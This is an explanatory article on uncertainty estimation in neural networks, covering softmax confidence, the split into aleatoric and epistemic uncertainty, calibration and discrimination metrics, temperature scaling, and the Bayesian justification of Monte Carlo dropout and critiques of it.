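# Uncertainty estimation in neural networks: Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and self-knowledge in language models

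## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it is scored

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples sets the weights so that inputs such as photographs or sentences produce the desired outputs. The trained network then gives an output for any input in the right format, even if it is unlike the training examples. For instance, a network trained to label photographs as "cat" or "dog" will give one of those labels to a photograph of a teapot, and the label will look the same as a correct one. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to attach a number to each prediction indicating how likely it is to be wrong.

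*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a "supervisor", software that monitors the uncertainty of each prediction and discards the prediction when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For example, a self-driving car then stops at the side of the road, or a doctor reads the scan instead of the machine. This works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable, so it matters how they are produced and checked.

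### The probabilities a network already gives

Most networks that sort things into classes produce something that looks like an uncertainty estimate for free. The last layer computes one raw score, called a logit, for each of the K possible labels. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For three labels with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The 0.67 may differ from the actual chance that the first label is right.

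A language model's last step uses the same formula. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) covers both cases. For a language model, the input is the text so far, the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and K is the size of the vocabulary. The paper also distinguishes between how well next-token probabilities match the way text actually continues and how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. Asked for the capital of France, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The", because "The capital is Paris" is also a good answer. "Paris" then has only a moderate probability as the first token, although there is no doubt about the city.

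A deeper problem with the softmax value, in classifiers and language models alike, is that it is computed from the logits alone, with no term for how many training examples resembled the present input. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate the consequence with an idealised two-class problem. The training data occupy a strip in the middle, and the curve the network has fitted to them continues outside it. At a point far to one side, the logit is so large that the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. A gap of 2 between two logits corresponds to a softmax value of 0.88, and a gap of 10 to 0.99995, so a curve that keeps climbing soon produces near-certainty in a region where the network had no training data.

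Gal and Ghahramani add a shaded band to the sketch to represent the other curves that would have fitted the data about as well. The band is narrow near the data and wide far from it, and passing the whole band through the softmax instead of the single curve removes the extreme confidence. The sketch is not an experiment, so it does not show how often real networks behave this way. It does show that a high softmax value does not establish that a network knows the answer, since the value can arise without supporting evidence.

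### Noise in the world and gaps in the learning

The shaded band corresponds to only one of two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data or the question, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Weiss and Tonella illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4, where only the writer knows which. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a 4 written as the Roman numeral IV, which is clear to a person, but a network that was not trained on Roman numerals has no way to get it right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats the example of a forecaster who can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from very little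 data.

A single softmax output cannot separate the two cases, since 50% is 50% either way. The Bayesian approach can, at least in principle. Rather than committing to one setting of the weights, it keeps every setting that is plausible given the training data D and averages their predictions, each weighted by its plausibility:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the label and w one full setting of the weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Instead, people collect a few networks, or random variants of one network, and take the plain average of their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two ways to get such a collection. Each network in the collection is called a member.

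Once there are several members, entropy gives a way to split the uncertainty. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measures in bits how spread out they are: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a sure thing. For any collection of members,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Information theorists call the disagreement term mutual information. It measures how much one would expect to learn about which member is right from seeing the true label. Researchers usually call the left side "total" uncertainty, the average entropy "aleatoric" and the disagreement "epistemic".

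Suppose an ensemble has two members and the question is yes-or-no. If both members give "yes" a probability of 50%, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one member instead gives "yes" 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each member has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, which leaves about 0.92 bits of disagreement. Splitting the total this way distinguishes a pair that agrees "yes" and "no" are equally likely from a pair with confident, incompatible predictions, at least one of which is badly wrong.

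The split cannot detect mistakes that the members share. If both members give 99% to the same wrong label, the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the disagreement is 0.

### Does the split measure what its names promise?

The arithmetic above is beyond dispute. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are another matter, and critics have attacked them from two sides.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues make the more practical complaint that the disagreement term can be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If "epistemic" means the part that more data would remove, then epistemic uncertainty is the drop in entropy after the model has seen unlimited new data. The disagreement term estimates that drop using the model's own predictions of the new data, which are poor when the model has seen little data. They tested the estimate on very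 simple statistical models, for which the Bayesian calculation can be done exactly and enough data is sure to reveal the truth. Even there, the estimate could be far off at small sample sizes. There is no reason to expect it to be better for real networks, where the calculations are approximate and more data is not guaranteed to reveal the truth.

In some setups, total entropy estimates the long-run drop better than disagreement does, yet choosing new training examples by disagreement gives better models. They suggest this is because disagreement mostly tracks how much the *next* observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what matters when examples are picked a few at a time. They do not claim that this holds everywhere.

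The other attack is a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). It uses a world with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit, fixed in advance by another fair coin flip, determines the label at input 1. For that label, the disagreement term is 1 bit and the aleatoric term is 0, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. A single example at input 1 would reveal the bit, but more training examples at input 0 carry no information about it, so they never reduce the uncertainty. The usual measure therefore counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, even though none of it fits the usual definition, which is uncertainty that more training data removes.

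Young argues that people routinely take "more data" to mean more of the same, so replying that it always meant data of the right sort gives up the definition as they use it. The construction is extreme, but the same problem arises in milder cases, such as rare situations. If a small share of the training examples has input 1, the uncertainty eventually shrinks as the training set grows, but n examples barely reduce it while that share is well below one in n.

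A high disagreement score is weak grounds for promising that a bigger training set will fix the problem. This limitation matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, an agent forced to decide now may not care which kind of uncertainty it faces. That person needs a number that rises when errors are more likely, and the only way to find out whether it does is to compare it with actual errors. Bickford Smith and colleagues also stress that uncertainty computed from a model alone is not a reliable sign that the model deserves trust.

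### Two ways for a confidence to be good

Suppose each prediction comes with a confidence between 0 and 1 and is later marked right or wrong. *Calibration* means that the confidences match how often the predictions made with them are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p.

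The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (size of bin / number of predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

ECE uses absolute values, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and warned that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. Small differences between ECE values from different papers therefore mean very little.

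The other desirable property is *discrimination*, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual values. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Weiss and Tonella's definition of uncertainty quantification requires only discrimination, in the form of a number on any scale that rises strictly with the likelihood of an error.

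Two older scores measure both qualities together. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. (A version for problems with many labels sums over the labels, and some papers divide by the number of labels, which changes the scale.) The *log likelihood* is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what actually happened. With its sign flipped, it is the loss that most classifiers minimise during training. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99.99% confidence adds about 9.2 to the loss, twice as much as one at 99%, whereas the Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

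Both are *proper scoring rules*. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) defines these as scores whose expected value is best if and only if the forecast equals the true probabilities. For example, if an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for an exaggerated forecast of 1. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the exaggerated forecast would score better.

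Calibration and discrimination can come completely apart. Here are two forecasters who each get 70% of their answers right:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| ECE | 0 | about 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.24 |
| Average log loss | about 0.61 | about 0.70 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong. Someone with a thousand of A's answers can still expect about 300 errors, or decide that the whole service is not worth its price. Forecaster B is very overconfident, and every answer it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. B is still the better choice for a hospital, because staff can send every answer with confidence below 0.95 to a human, and the remaining 70% are all correct. Answering only when the confidence passes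 a threshold, and abstaining or deferring otherwise, is called *selective prediction*. It doesn't help with A, which gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold lets through either all of them or none.

A does better on both proper scores because they grade the confidences as stated, and B's are very poor. But B is easy to repair. A small batch of marked answers would show that B gives 0.99 to right answers and 0.9 to wrong ones, and changing those values to 1 and 0 would make B perfect on every row of the table. Changing A's values can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives them all the same confidence. Discrimination is therefore harder to obtain than calibration, and a good ECE alone is not very impressive.

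### Temperature scaling, and which way networks err

The standard repair for a real classifier is not much more complicated than relabelling. *Temperature scaling* divides all logits by a single positive number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from before, T = 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to about 0.51. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network predicts the same labels and its accuracy doesn't change. To choose T, we find the value that gives the highest log likelihood on labelled examples not used in training.

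Mattei and Loureiro prove that this fit is easy and has a single best value as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero and every prediction becomes certain. With a small held-out set, the network can avoid mistakes by chance, and the fit then makes it more overconfident than before. They also trace the idea back to the statistician Cox, who used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

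Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, which limits what it can correct. If forecaster B's confidences came from a two-label softmax, no temperature would bring the 0.9 below one half, so the wrong answers would still look more likely right than wrong. With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged, and hence the AUROC. With more labels the ranking can change, but the temperature is not fitted for that purpose.

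Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling as a remedy for overconfidence in deep networks. They compared an early five-layer network with the far deeper networks of 2017 and found the deeper ones more accurate but much too confident. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 0.165. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.013, while a more flexible correction with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out examples and raised it to 0.255. Their explanation for the overconfidence is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence in those classifications, and large networks have the capacity to do so. They did not claim to have proved this, and the explanation is probably incomplete. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*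 (2025) cites a result that logistic regression, a far simpler method, is overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

The claim that modern neural networks are overconfident, common in the field for some years, no longer holds as a general rule. Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the newest and most accurate were well calibrated, notably those without convolutions (the small sliding filters on which older image networks rely). Neither model size nor the amount of training data fully explained the difference, so they suspected that architecture played a role.

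In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested a later generation of networks and found that they were instead underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated whatever their generation. It seems that nobody can tell from a network's date or type whether it will be overconfident or underconfident, and that one has to measure calibration on data like one's own.

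A calibration measurement can also become unreliable under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is now given, which is when people most want a warning. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and similar effects at five levels of severity. For EVA, another of the recent networks, a temperature fitted on clean pictures raised the ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, compared with leaving the network uncorrected. The correction had raised the confidence of an underconfident network, so when corruption lowered its accuracy, the underconfidence that would have offset the drop was gone.

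### Whether calibration error should be zero

The discussion so far assumes that lower calibration error is better and that zero is ideal. In *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, Gopal (2021) argues that zero is the wrong target for a model that has seen only finite data and accurately represents its uncertainty.

His example uses measurements instead of labels. Each measurement is drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 around an unknown centre. The model's distribution for that centre is also a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 0. The variances add, so the best available forecast for any measurement is a bell curve around 0 with variance 2, which puts half of the measurements below 0. If the true centre is 0.5, which is quite plausible under the model's distribution, only about 31% of the measurements fall below 0, no matter how many are collected. The calibration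 error never goes away, and a strict calibration test would reject the model even though its forecast was the best available.

Worse, a false model can have zero calibration error. Suppose the measurements come from a bell curve around 0 with variance 2. The calibration error is then zero, but the model is false because it gives the measurements a variance of 1 around some centre, and no choice of centre makes that variance 2.

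The forecasts in the example all miss in the same direction because the measurements share one centre. If each measurement had its own centre, the same forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. A classifier's test images are like the measurements that share a centre, because whatever the network has failed to learn about the world is the same for all of them.

This excuses a bad ECE less than it may seem. Gopal's model has only its initial knowledge. If it had a hundred measurements to learn from, its estimate of the centre would typically be off by only a tenth or so, and the share below its new midpoint would be within a few points of half. A user who has to act on a stated "90%" also suffers the same losses whether the calibration gap comes from bad modelling or from ignorance.

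Gopal offers a better reference point for ECE than zero. The method picks one member of the collection at random, treats it as the truth, uses it to generate labels for the test inputs, and computes the ECE of the full averaged model against those labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values to expect if the truth is one of the members. An observed ECE far above this range means that the model's estimated uncertainty does not account for its errors. An ECE far below the range, even exactly zero, is also a sign of a problem.

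## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout obtains a collection of networks from a single trained one. It reuses dropout, a training technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time and estimating uncertainty from the spread of the outputs. They also gave the spread a Bayesian justification, and this justification has drawn most of the criticism of the method.

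### Dropout in training

A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Another, TanH, maps every total to a value between −1 and 1.

With dropout, each time the training program processes an example, it independently keeps each unit with probability p or sets its output to zero with probability 1 − p, the dropout rate. The resulting pattern of kept and dropped units is called a mask. The program computes the error with the mask in place, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and draws a new mask for the next example. Since any unit may be missing, the network cannot depend heavily on one particular combination of units.

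After training, the randomness normally stops. Every unit stays on, and the program multiplies the weights by p so that each layer receives about the same total input as it did on average in training. (Many implementations divide by p during training instead.) The same input then always produces the same output.

### Leaving the randomness on

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network T times, with a new mask each time, and collects the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a network that predicts a number, the prediction and its variance are

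mean = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean²

The first term of the variance, the inverse of the precision τ, represents measurement noise and is the same for every input. The last two terms together give the spread of the outputs across masks, which is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty.

The spread in the outputs comes from the random dropout masks. Suppose a small network's output is the sum of two weighted inputs, 2 and 1, and dropout keeps each with probability 0.5, without rescaling. The four possible masks are equally likely and give outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5 and the mean of their squares is 3.5, so the variance is 3.5 − 1.5² = 1.25. More generally, if dropout keeps each contribution cₖ independently with probability p, the variance of the sum is p(1 − p) Σ cₖ².

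This calculation does not use the training data, so the variance is 1.25 whether the weights were fitted to ten examples or ten million. More data can reduce the variance only by changing the weights or the dropout rate. One way is to make the contributions more redundant. If a hundred equal contributions of 0.03 produced the same mean of 1.5, the variance would be only 0.0225. With a squared-error loss, training somewhat favors a lower variance at the training inputs, because the expected loss over masks equals the squared error of the mean output plus the variance across masks.

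For a classifier, one averages the T softmax outputs. Treating each dropout mask as an ensemble member, one can split the entropy of this average into the average entropy of the individual outputs and the disagreement among them. There is no 1/τ term. Gal and Ghahramani also suggest the variation ratio, the share of passes whose top label differs from the most common one.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) used 1,000 forward passes for its plots but described 10 as enough for a reasonable estimate. Whether 10 is enough depends on the accuracy needed. If the outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 10 passes is typically off by almost half its value, compared with about 14% for 100 passes.

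### The Bayesian derivation

The exact Bayesian prediction averages over p(w | D), the distribution of plausible weight settings. Variational inference replaces this distribution with a simpler one, q(w), chosen from a family of distributions that are easy to sample from. The chosen q(w) is the one closest to p(w | D), as measured by the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = ∫ q log(q/p), which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

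Gal and Ghahramani's family consists of masked networks. Layer i has a matrix Mᵢ of learned weights, and a draw from q turns it into a random matrix

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ)

where each entry of zᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. A zero wipes out a whole column of the matrix, which has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds that column. One draw from q is therefore one pass through the network with dropout. (In Gal and Ghahramani's appendix, the weights in each group actually come from one of two narrow bell curves, around the learned values or around zero, which keeps the divergence finite.)

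Minimising the divergence from p(w | D) amounts to minimising

−∫ q(w) log p(Y | X, w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

Here X and Y are the training inputs and outputs, and p(w) is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data are observed. The first term measures how badly the masked networks fit the data on average. The second term penalizes moving away from the prior.

The first term is a sum of N integrals, one per training example. Gal and Ghahramani replace each integral with its value at a single random mask, −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ŵₙ). This estimate is noisy but correct on average. Dropout training computes the same estimate, since it uses a fresh mask for every example. They approximate the second term by p l²/2 times the sum of the squared weights, plus a similar penalty on the biases (the constants that each unit adds to its total). Here l is the length-scale of the prior, and a larger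 l makes smaller weights more probable under the prior.

Dividing everything by τN, and leaving out the biases, gives

(1/N) Σ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + (p l² / 2τN) Σ ‖Mᵢ‖²

where E is the ordinary loss, for regression half the squared error. People who train with dropout often minimise just such a sum already: the average loss plus λ times the squared weights, a penalty known as weight decay. Matching the two expressions gives the precision:

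τ = p l² / 2Nλ

With p = 0.9, l = 1, λ = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, the formula gives τ = 4.5 and a noise variance of about 0.22. With 10,000 examples and the same λ, the noise variance comes out ten times higher, although the measurements are no noisier. Keeping the same prior and noise level requires reducing λ in proportion to 1/N. In their regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani chose τ by its performance on held-out data, then used the formula to calculate the weight decay.

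If the derivation is right, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already carried out variational inference. Gal and Ghahramani describe dropout training as "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a deep Gaussian process stacks several of these. The approximation may still be poor, because training searches only a family of masked networks, and even the best distribution in that family may be a bad fit. The original objective also gives no way to choose p, so the user has to set it.

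### The original evidence

Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods, a variational method by Alex Graves and probabilistic backpropagation by José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams. They used ten regression datasets, ranging from 308 examples in the yacht dataset to 515,345 in the year-prediction dataset. Dropout had the best average log likelihood on all ten. It also had the lowest prediction error, or tied for the lowest after rounding, on nine. On the yacht dataset, probabilistic backpropagation had an error of 1.02, compared with 1.11 for dropout.

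These results give little evidence that the spread was larger where the errors were larger. The networks were small, mostly with 50 hidden units, and the dropout rates were 0.05 and 0.005. At the lower rate, about 78% of passes through 50 units drop none of them. Much of the predicted variance probably came from the constant 1/τ. When Gal and Ghahramani removed dropout on the Boston housing data, the log likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59, close to the −2.57 of probabilistic backpropagation. So a network with no spread nearly matched a dedicated Bayesian method. Part of dropout's remaining advantage came from better predictions, since dropout also reduced the error from 3.07 to 2.97.

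"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) illustrates the method with a rotated digit. LeNet, an early convolutional network, was trained on handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. It was then given twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last, and run 100 times on each with dropout still on. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images labelled 5, the softmax value from a single pass could be close to 1, but the values from all 100 passes were scattered over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A user who saw only one pass could miss this uncertainty, whereas the full spread would be a reason to have a person check the image. The example is convincing, but it uses only one digit.

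The extrapolation test used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from the earlier part of the record and then predicted the later part. None of them reproduced the yearly cycle. Far beyond the training data, a network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted a value of zero on the normalised scale, which was clearly wrong. With Monte Carlo dropout, the ReLU network's prediction was no better, but its spread grew with distance from the data. The TanH network's spread stayed bounded, and was so small that the paper plots eight standard deviations instead of two. The paper explains that the two kinds of unit correspond to different Gaussian processes, since TanH, unlike ReLU, levels off for large inputs. The choice of unit, which people usually make for other reasons, therefore affects whether the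 estimated uncertainty keeps growing as inputs move further from the training data.

TanH networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 began training with different spreads but ended with almost the same spread, which favours the Bayesian reading. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that both were approaching the uncertainty of the underlying Gaussian process.

The last experiment used the spread to make decisions in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent moved through a simple two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. Before each action, it made one pass with dropout and chose the action that looked best under that mask, a version of a strategy called Thompson sampling. After an initial period of random moves, it reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches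 of training. An agent using the usual strategy, which takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise, needed 175 batches. The dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, because it was still making random choices when the other agent had largely stopped doing so. The experiment shows that dropout noise can be useful for exploration, but it doesn't test whether the amount of noise accurately reflects the agent's uncertainty.

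### More data, same spread

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, set two requirements for approximate inference methods. The family of distributions must contain a good approximation to the exact Bayesian answer, and training must find it. They also note that the dropout objective is not strictly a variational bound, so the derivation is not fully rigorous. The main objections, however, concern the method's results.

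Bayesian uncertainty should fall as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that dropout at a fixed rate lacks this property. Repeating every training example a hundred times leaves the average loss unchanged for every setting of the weights, so the best weights and the distribution of outputs across masks don't change either. An agent that has tried an action a hundred times with the same result is therefore as uncertain about it as an agent that has tried it once.

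Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", since real datasets rarely consist of exact copies. But the problem also arises without copies, because two large samples from the same source have nearly the same average loss, even if one is ten times the size of the other, so one would expect nearly the same spread from both. The lemma also holds the weight decay fixed, while the derivation requires it to shrink as the data grow, as Foong and colleagues mention in a footnote. This objection answers the lemma as stated but doesn't help much, since weaker weight decay still leaves the same share of units switched off and reduces the pressure towards small weights.

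The better reply is to let the dropout rate fall. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the rate should go to zero with unlimited data, and they thank Osband for discussions that led to the work. They explain that at a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which makes it fit the data less well. Researchers had therefore tuned the rate by hand. This tuning takes a lot of computing for large networks, and in reinforcement learning, researchers would have to repeat it every time the agent collected more data.

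Their method learns the rate during training, along with the weights. Writing r for the dropout rate, the penalty for moving away from the prior contains the term

−(K/N) · H(r), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

K is the number of units that dropout acts on, and N is the number of examples. The entropy H(r) is largest at r = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards one half. The pull is stronger in wider networks and weaker with more data. Fitting the data pulls the rate towards zero. In ordinary dropout r is constant, so the term makes no difference and people leave it out.

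There is a technical obstacle. Training works by making small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss, and a mask of zeros and ones jumps instead of changing smoothly with r. Gal and colleagues replace the coin flip with a number between 0 and 1:

z̃ = sigmoid( [log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and u is a random number drawn uniformly from the same range. The program multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z̃. For a small t, such as the 0.1 in their code, z̃ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the unit is almost fully on or off. But z̃ now changes smoothly with r, so training can adjust the rate.

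They tested this on points scattered around a straight line with noise of known size. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the spread shrank, and the estimated noise approached its true value. In a task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the rate and the spread also fell as the agent gathered experience, and it earned as much reward as an agent with a fixed rate of 0.1. On a benchmark of street scenes, learning the rate improved the calibration of a network that labels every pixel, but raised its score only slightly, from 67.2 with a hand-tuned rate to 67.4.

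Results on the standard regression datasets were mixed. Concrete dropout had a worse average rank in log likelihood than ordinary dropout (3.56 against 2.56), and reached a similar rank (2.44) only after a final refit of the noise level. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that it improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast the uncertainty converges or how far it ends up from the exact answer. Concrete dropout therefore resolves the objection that the dropout rate ignores the data, but does not establish that the spread is the right size.

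### The 1,024 networks that miss the truth

The exact Bayesian answer is usually unavailable, so approximate methods such as Monte Carlo dropout can't be compared with it. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem where the exact answer can be worked out by hand. The true function is a sum of ten fixed bumps, spaced evenly along a line, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Each method infers the ten weights from noisy measurements of this function, with the noise level known. The exact posterior, p(w | D), is a single ten-dimensional Gaussian.

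Dropout can keep or drop each of the ten bumps, so the one learned set of weights has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masked versions. The approximate posterior consists only of these 1,024 points. None of them matched the true weights, so dropout gave the true weights a probability of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the dropout posterior and the exact posterior was infinite. A mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own independent bell curve, had a divergence of about 3.2, and the most flexible bell-curve approximation had a divergence of about 0.8.

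The objection about zero probability would apply to any finite set of networks. Five separately trained networks give zero probability to every weight setting except their own five, and a list of a thousand exact draws from the true posterior would almost certainly leave out the true weights too. For averaging predictions, the functions on the list need to surround the truth about as widely as the evidence warrants, and a finite list can do that.

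Le Folgoc and colleagues have a better objection, about where the points lie. Draws from the exact posterior would cluster around weights that fit the data. Dropout's 1,024 points come from setting different subsets of the ten learned weights to zero, so those ten numbers fix the position of every point. Dropout therefore produces many separate peaks even though the exact posterior has only one. As in the small example, the spread at any input is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions of the ten bumps. It is large where the learned bumps are tall and small where they are low, whether or not there are measurements nearby.

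They suggest reading dropout as a change to the model, in which every weight has a switch that is on with probability p and, under the prior, many of the switches are off. The method then makes a single best guess at the weights and samples the switches from the prior, without learning from the data which ones should be on. They call the result "essentially non-Bayesian". Concrete dropout partly fixes this by learning the rates, but Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, object that it learns one rate per layer and no separate uncertainty for each weight.

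Osband's lemma also applies in part to ensembles of separately trained networks. If the networks minimise the same average loss from different random starts, duplicating the data leaves their solutions unchanged too. However, these networks can agree completely wherever they all fit the data, while dropout with a fixed rate and a finite number of units keeps some spread as long as the units' contributions are not zero.

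### Gaps between the data

The spread of predictions across dropout masks should ideally increase between two groups of training examples, where the network has to guess. Foong and colleagues proved that this can't happen in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units when dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. In such a network, the variance across masks is a convex function of the input. Along a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends, so if the spread is small at both groups of examples, it is small everywhere between them.

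Because dropout leaves the inputs alone, each hidden unit has a fixed value for a given input, and the only random part is whether that value reaches the output. The variance is therefore a weighted sum of the hidden units' squared values, as in the small example with inputs of 2 and 1. Each unit's value is zero on one side of a boundary and increases linearly on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upwards, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the variance is convex too. This holds for any weights, so changing the prior, the weight decay or the training procedure can't make the variance non-convex.

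Dropout's confidence between clusters of data would not be a fault of the method if exact Bayesian inference behaved the same way, as it does for simple linear models. Foong and colleagues tested this on two clusters of points in a plane, using a network of 50 hidden units. They compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and with the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it becomes infinitely wide. These two references agreed closely, and both showed clearly more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, whereas dropout was equally confident in both places.

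If dropout also acts on the inputs, Foong and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, which covers the origin instead of every point between the data. With two or more hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. They proved that if the inputs are not dropped, a network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function arbitrarily closely, at any dropout rate. Deeper networks therefore meet the first requirement, at least for means and variances.

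They do not seem to meet the second. Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks on the same two clusters and compared the spread with that of the Gaussian process at 300 points along the line between them. In the gap, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. They also started variational training from settings that already gave the right pattern of uncertainty, and the training removed it. This suggests the objective is at least part of the cause.

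The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic about depth. It presents the result for deeper networks as promising and includes an example in which uncertainty estimates in a gap in the data improve with more layers. However, the example uses mean-field variational inference, so it does not show that depth helps dropout.

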